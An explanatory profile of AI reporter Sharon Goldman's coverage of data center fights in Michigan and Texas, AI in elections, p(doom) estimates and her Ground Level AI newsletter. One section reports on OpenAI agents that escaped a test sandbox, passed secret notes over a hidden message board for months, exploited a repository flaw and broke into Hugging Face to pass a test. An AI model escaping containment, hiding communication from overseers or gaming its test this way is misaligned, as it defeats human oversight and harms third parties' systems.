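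Within weeks the township signed a court-approved agreement, and construction began in November. The agreement limits noise, water use and expansion, and gives the township roughly $14 million in community benefits. The money goes to the fire department, farmland preservation and a community fund, according to TV20 Detroit's *Oracle, OpenAI 'Barn' data center breaks ground in Saline Township*. The podcast's hosts compared the $14 million with the project's $16 billion cost and the township's $1 million annual budget, and Goldman's article supports all three figures. The payment is about 0.09 percent of the project's cost and about 14 times the township's annual budget. Goldman said on the podcast that it was only the upfront part and that tax revenue was supposed to follow.

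State officials had begun courting OpenAI long before Saline Township received an application. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office contacted the company in February 2025, and that Whitmer met by video that spring with Sam Altman, Related Digital and the power company DTE. By May the developer had a deal to buy the site. Goldman found no evidence that anyone at the meeting had named Saline Township, and Whitmer's office would not say what they discussed.

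Kathryn Haushalter, a former Marine who lives across the road with her husband and five children, tried to join the lawsuit in December to undo the settlement. She argued that the board had not approved it properly in public. A rezoning can trigger a referendum in Michigan, but the settlement allowed construction without a formal rezoning, so residents never got that vote. In February a judge rejected her motion because it came late and the deal was already under way. The judge also cited a video of the board voting in an open meeting, although the minutes conflicted with it. Haushalter planned to appeal.

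Related Digital told Goldman that opponents were spreading misinformation. Its spokesperson said the closed-loop cooling system would need about as much water as an ordinary office building, and the company promised to pay for all its electricity at no cost to Michigan families. Outsiders could not easily check the electricity claim. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected that the companies had heavily redacted the power contracts before releasing them, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). The campus is expected to draw about a quarter of DTE's current peak capacity.

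Some residents thought the board had given up too easily, and one of them started a recall campaign against three members, including Marion. Goldman's article makes a good case for the board. Sarah Mills, a University of Michigan professor who studies land use and had no part in the dispute, agreed that the board had few good options once the developer sued. But the township settled, so no judge decided whether its refusal was illegal, and the prediction that it would have lost comes mainly from the lawyers who advised it not to fight. Goldman added on the podcast that by settling, the township had at least kept some control over how the developer would build.

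A week after the story appeared, the township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in tears at a public meeting and said she could no longer take the threats, according to 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*.

### Two towns in Texas

The last of the four stories, *Two mayors, one $10 billion AI data center, and a growing divide* (Goldman, 2026), came out on June 16, 2026, six days after the news that Goldman was leaving. It covers a proposal by a new developer, Infrakey, to build a campus of nearly one gigawatt on 520 acres of farmland near Waco. The land borders Ross, a town of 200 people. Lacy Lakeview, a suburb of 7,500 about seven miles south, hoped to annex the site and collect up to $50 million a year in taxes.

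Jim Jaska, the 80-year-old mayor of Ross, had coached Lacy Lakeview's mayor, Charles Wilson, in junior high school. Jaska did not oppose data centers in principle but thought there were better places for this one, and many of his neighbors feared heavy trucks and flooding. Wilson's city had a full sewer main that might cost $18 million to expand. Infrakey offered to take treated wastewater for cooling, so the city could earn money from something it now pays to dispose of.

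Texas law gives owners of unincorporated land wide freedom to build, and Ross has no power to tax or regulate the site. Annexation is also difficult, because Lacy Lakeview would have to connect itself to the land through a three-mile corridor of private property, with the owners' consent, and may need written permission from Waco. The Waco Bridge's *Lacy Lakeview needs Waco’s help to realize its data center dreams* (2026) had reported a month earlier that Waco also controlled infrastructure the project needed, and that the talks were not going well.

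The city had made no final decision. In December 2025 it signed a nonbinding memorandum making Infrakey its exclusive development partner for 12 months. Amy Gage, who ran for the city council to protest the plan, took her seat in May. Wilson, who called his position "tough love", argued that someone would develop the land anyway and that a pig farm with 50,000 animals would be worse. Jaska said Wilson had suggested that Ross take a share of the tax money. Jaska said he would not treat his neighbors that way.

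Pat Curry, the area's Republican state representative, doubted that the data center was real. He told Goldman that everything about it looked like "a setup, if you will, to raise money". Infrakey pointed to its spending on engineering and power deposits, said it was in exclusive talks with a large customer it did not name, and attributed Curry's criticism to election-year politics. Goldman raised this question well into the story, after a headline that presents the $10 billion data center as a fact. The question matters because the towns are quarreling over taxes and traffic that may never come. The Arizona project had no tenant either when she wrote about it, so two of her four cases were speculative projects by land developers. The other two, Hyperion and the Saline campus, were backed by some of the world's richest technology companies.

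### Data centers in elections

Goldman had predicted that such disputes would affect elections before she published any of the four stories. She published *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (2025) on November 5, the day after Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and two seats on Georgia's utility commission. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger had called on technology companies to pay their "fair share" for the power grid. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill had backed a bill to make data centers help fund it. In Georgia, Peter Hubbard had complained of "sweetheart deals" for big technology companies while residents paid much higher electricity rates.

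The evidence did not fully support the headline. Goldman acknowledged in the article that there were no exit polls to show whether voters had data centers in mind. All three campaigns were also about electricity bills, and voters could have been angry about those without caring about data centers. Later evidence better supported her forecast that data centers could become an issue in the 2026 midterms. By that summer, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, held a rally in front of the Saline site.

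### Secrecy, conspiracy theories and reporting in person

By May 7, 2026, Goldman had visited five communities in the four states. The Saline story had quickly drawn hundreds of thousands of views, and in her Eye on AI column that day, *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*, she wrote that she suspected it reflected a wider feeling that the AI boom had become "physical, visible, and political".

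She was also disturbed by what she read in Facebook groups opposed to data centers. Some members called the buildings military bases or tools for "population control". Others claimed officials put data centers on farmland so people could no longer grow food. Goldman thought these theories spread because of a "trust vacuum" left by opaque planning, confusing technical language and rushed timetables. On the podcast she also blamed nondisclosure agreements, because they let developers and state officials negotiate for months before residents hear anything. She feared the theories would drown out legitimate complaints about water and power and could become dangerous before the November elections.

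Her explanation is plausible, and the early talks in Michigan and Louisiana fit it. But she had no evidence that conspiracy theories were more common where planning had been more secret, and people in a Facebook group may live nowhere near a data center. She recommended that companies explain the future they are building and involve communities in shaping it. The second recommendation fits her reporting better, because Haushalter fought harder as she learned more about zoning law and groundwater.

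Goldman learned things on these visits that she could not have found in an announcement. In Louisiana, people who worked around Hyperion told her that Meta had quietly acquired about 1,400 more acres, and she saw crews already at work there. At a township meeting in Saline in March, she noticed that residents had mostly stopped asking how to prevent the project and wanted to know about trucks and dust. In her newsletter that month, *Inside Meta’s chaotic AI boomtown in rural Louisiana* (2026), Goldman said reporting from the site mattered because Hyperion was further along than most similar projects and might show other towns what to expect.

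The visits also made her more cautious than some of the people who praised them. When a podcast host suggested that AI hardware was worthless after about three years, she answered that companies still used Nvidia chips that were three to five years old. She also told the hosts that a town cannot reject a project just because it dislikes it, since zoning laws limit its power and differ from state to state. When asked what the rest of the press was missing, she named the strength of the backlash. Curry had told her that no Texas politician was paying attention to data centers a year earlier, but that candidates were now putting them in their platforms.

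## Independent reporting at Ground Level AI since June 2026

Goldman announced on social media that she was leaving Fortune to start a new venture, and Roush reported the news on June 10, 2026. In her farewell, she wrote that she was proud of her reporting on frontier labs, cloud companies, data centers and policymakers, and of "landing my first cover story". She thanked its subject, Alexandr Wang.

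Roush (2026) described the venture on June 16 in *Goldman launches Ground Level AI*. The same day, Fortune published Goldman's story about the two Texas mayors, the last from her time on staff. On August 9, the magazine published another article by her, about why companies want AI model routers, which send each request to the model best suited to it, often a cheaper one. Fortune lists the article on her author page, which describes her as a "former AI reporter".

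### A beat defined by effects

Ground Level AI is a newsletter and podcast on Substack, a platform where writers can sell subscriptions directly to readers. Goldman promised original reporting, exclusive interviews and news analysis two to three times a week. She had published about as often at Fortune, where she and her colleagues shared bylines and took turns writing its newsletter.

Goldman said Ground Level AI had "one big question: What happens when AI meets the real world?" She listed its topics as the construction of AI infrastructure, companies' use of AI, security, policy, the consequences for society, and geopolitics. "To say you're covering AI today is like boiling the ocean," she told The Media Copilot, Pete Pachal's podcast about AI and the media. Her question moves model releases and Silicon Valley headlines into the background, but it still leaves her free to write about almost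 any use or effect of AI.

Goldman gave a similar explanation to Curtis Sparrer, a public relations executive who interviewed her for the podcast AI Realized. In Bospar's *What One of AI’s Best-Sourced Reporters Actually Reads* (2026), she said her work was "not just about the models and the benchmarks" but about what happens when the tools meet other systems, "both physical and digital". Her data center series had already covered the physical side. For the digital side, she said she was talking to many corporate technology and security chiefs and engineering leaders, and wanted to meet more.

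The new beat is partly a return to her freelance work, when she wrote for executives deciding which technology to buy. Now she was asking such executives what happened after they bought it. She told Sparrer about companies whose developers set Claude Code a task, went to lunch and came back to find that it had "spent $1,000 just during lunch". She named no company, so the anecdote does not show how common such bills are, but it helps explain why a company might want a router that sends easy work to a cheaper model.

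### Putting odds on catastrophe

Goldman also returned to existential risk with a long article on how people came to put precise odds on an AI catastrophe such as human extinction. One person's estimate of those odds is usually called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Her 2023 stories on extinction claims had mostly covered who was making them and who paid for the warnings.

The term reached a much wider public in September 2026. On September 8, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years. A post about the same danger by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, went viral that week. By September 9, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) was explaining the feared outcomes to Axios readers.

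These estimates are hard to compare. Wright (2026) reports in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put his p(doom) between 10 and 25 percent. Wright quotes that range without a deadline, whereas Hubinger's figure covers only the death of everyone within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10 percent chance over a decade would mean a little over 1 percent a year and about 65 percent over a century. Two people who agree about the yearly risk can therefore have very different p(doom)s because one is looking further ahead. They may also define doom differently, since some people include a permanent loss of human control even if nobody dies from it.

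People also cannot check such a forecast the way they check a weather forecaster's, by counting how often it rains on days given a 10 percent chance, because human extinction can happen only once. Humanity's survival over the next ten years would not refute someone who gave extinction a 10 percent chance, because that person also expected humanity to survive.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the practice of estimating P(doom) by asking "why not just make up a number" when there are too many considerations to keep in one's head. Kyunghyun Cho had made a similar objection more carefully in 2023, telling Goldman that choosing how probable each future is, and how bad, is not hard science.

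The objection is a good reason to distrust the decimal places, but a weaker reason to drop the numbers. "AI could kill us all" is compatible with a chance of one in a million or one in two, and governments should respond very differently to each. Listeners can at least learn from a rough number which of these the speaker means. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, published in Fortune, Forlini (2026) made a separate complaint that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger, which even a good estimate of the probability would not address.

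### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goldman was about to attend her third Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas, and expected "a tremendous amount of news" there.

On August 5, two OpenAI employees, safety researcher Eric Wallace and security engineer Michael Dalton, discussed the incident on stage. Goldman's report on the session was an early success for Ground Level AI. Fortune, which she had left seven weeks earlier, relied on it the next day for what OpenAI had said. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) credited Ground Level AI for the news that the origins of the breach went back to May 7, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, more than two months before the agents got into Hugging Face.

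Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covered the same talk and added that on May 26 OpenAI's internal research model found and exploited a flaw in Artifactory, another company's file repository that was connected to OpenAI's closed-off test environment, or sandbox. Together the two reports show that the July break-in followed weeks of related activity on OpenAI's own systems.

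They also correct Goldman's own earlier account. Before the conference, she described to Sparrer a single agent "so determined to reach its goal, like a good student", that it broke out, took some data from Hugging Face and brought it back to pass its test. Fortune reported that, according to OpenAI, the agents had worked together and passed secret notes for months before the attack. Goldman's version was easy to follow but left out this coordination, which is much of what made the incident alarming.

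On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had used a secret message board to carry out the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two firms to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their analysis therefore cannot confirm what happened in May, and the public still depends largely on OpenAI's disclosures about that period, including what Wallace and Dalton said at Black Hat.

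Goldman also covered a dispute over the incident between specialists in AI safety and in cybersecurity. A security team can patch a flaw in a file repository and build a stronger sandbox, but a patch does not change a model's tendency to look for the next flaw, which is a problem for alignment researchers. Goldman told Sparrer that her cybersecurity sources were "mostly optimistic that we can fix these things", because attackers need time to catch up just as defenders do. That argument is reasonable for human criminals who are still learning to use AI, but less reassuring for the agents at OpenAI, which had already found a way out of their sandbox.

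### Religious thinkers and data center supporters

Goldman also wrote for Ground Level AI about a meeting between Anthropic and religious thinkers. The company had consulted such thinkers because some of its staff felt out of their depth, according to people who advised it. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, the head of AI and Faith, which advises technology companies on ethics, recalled Anthropic employees saying, "These questions have become too big for us." Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's interview request, so this account comes only from the advisers.

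The subject was topical because Pope Leo XIV had presented his first encyclical, about 40,000 words on AI, on May 25. He called for AI to be "disarmed" rather than rejected. A company can learn from talks of this kind what troubles people outside the industry, but the talks give those people no power over what it builds. It is therefore useful for a reporter to ask whether anything in a model or a policy changes afterwards.

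In Washington, Goldman reported on a party for supporters of data centers. For her Fortune series, she had mostly reported from places where the centers are built, and the party let her see the people promoting them nationally. Local opposition had given them reason to organize. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) found in July that it had blocked or delayed dozens of AI infrastructure projects worth billions of dollars. To influence AI policy, technology leaders were also putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

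The Brookings finding also shows that opponents were having more success nationally than in Goldman's four towns, where they had not stopped any of the projects when her stories appeared. A reader of the series could easily conclude that opponents hardly ever stop a project.

### Sources, tools and the business of journalism

Goldman told Sparrer that she uses X because the AI world is there and it gives her "a visceral kind of feeling from people right on the ground". But she said many of the people posting have "very serious agendas", and even after four years of daily coverage she sometimes looks them up to find out where they are coming from. With the RAND report in 2023, she had learned after publication that sources she had treated as separate were connected. She considers most of Elon Musk's agendas self-serving, meant to benefit his businesses and his politics. For a broader view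 she reads The Economist, the Financial Times and other established newspapers.

She also relies on specialists with "bona fides for their little part of the AI landscape". Her examples were Joshua Saxe, a former Meta researcher who works on AI and cybersecurity and had been a guest on her podcast, and Nathan Lambert, who had criticized Anthropic in her June story about Claude Fable 5. Her check still applies to specialists. Lambert, for example, works on open models, so he knew what the hidden limits meant for researchers but also had a professional interest in opposing them.

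Goldman also uses AI as a reporting partner, editor and research assistant, according to The Media Copilot's notes on her interview. She can reject a bad edit when she sees it, but an invented fact in a research summary may look real until she checks it against the source.

Goldman does not expect AI to make reporters unnecessary. She told Sparrer that she was "very optimistic" about journalism because people need it more than ever, though she thought its business models would keep changing. She knew from decades of watching technology eliminate her jobs that people can need reporting without paying for it. She said she felt strongly that people should support independent journalism "right now", which by then included her own newsletter.
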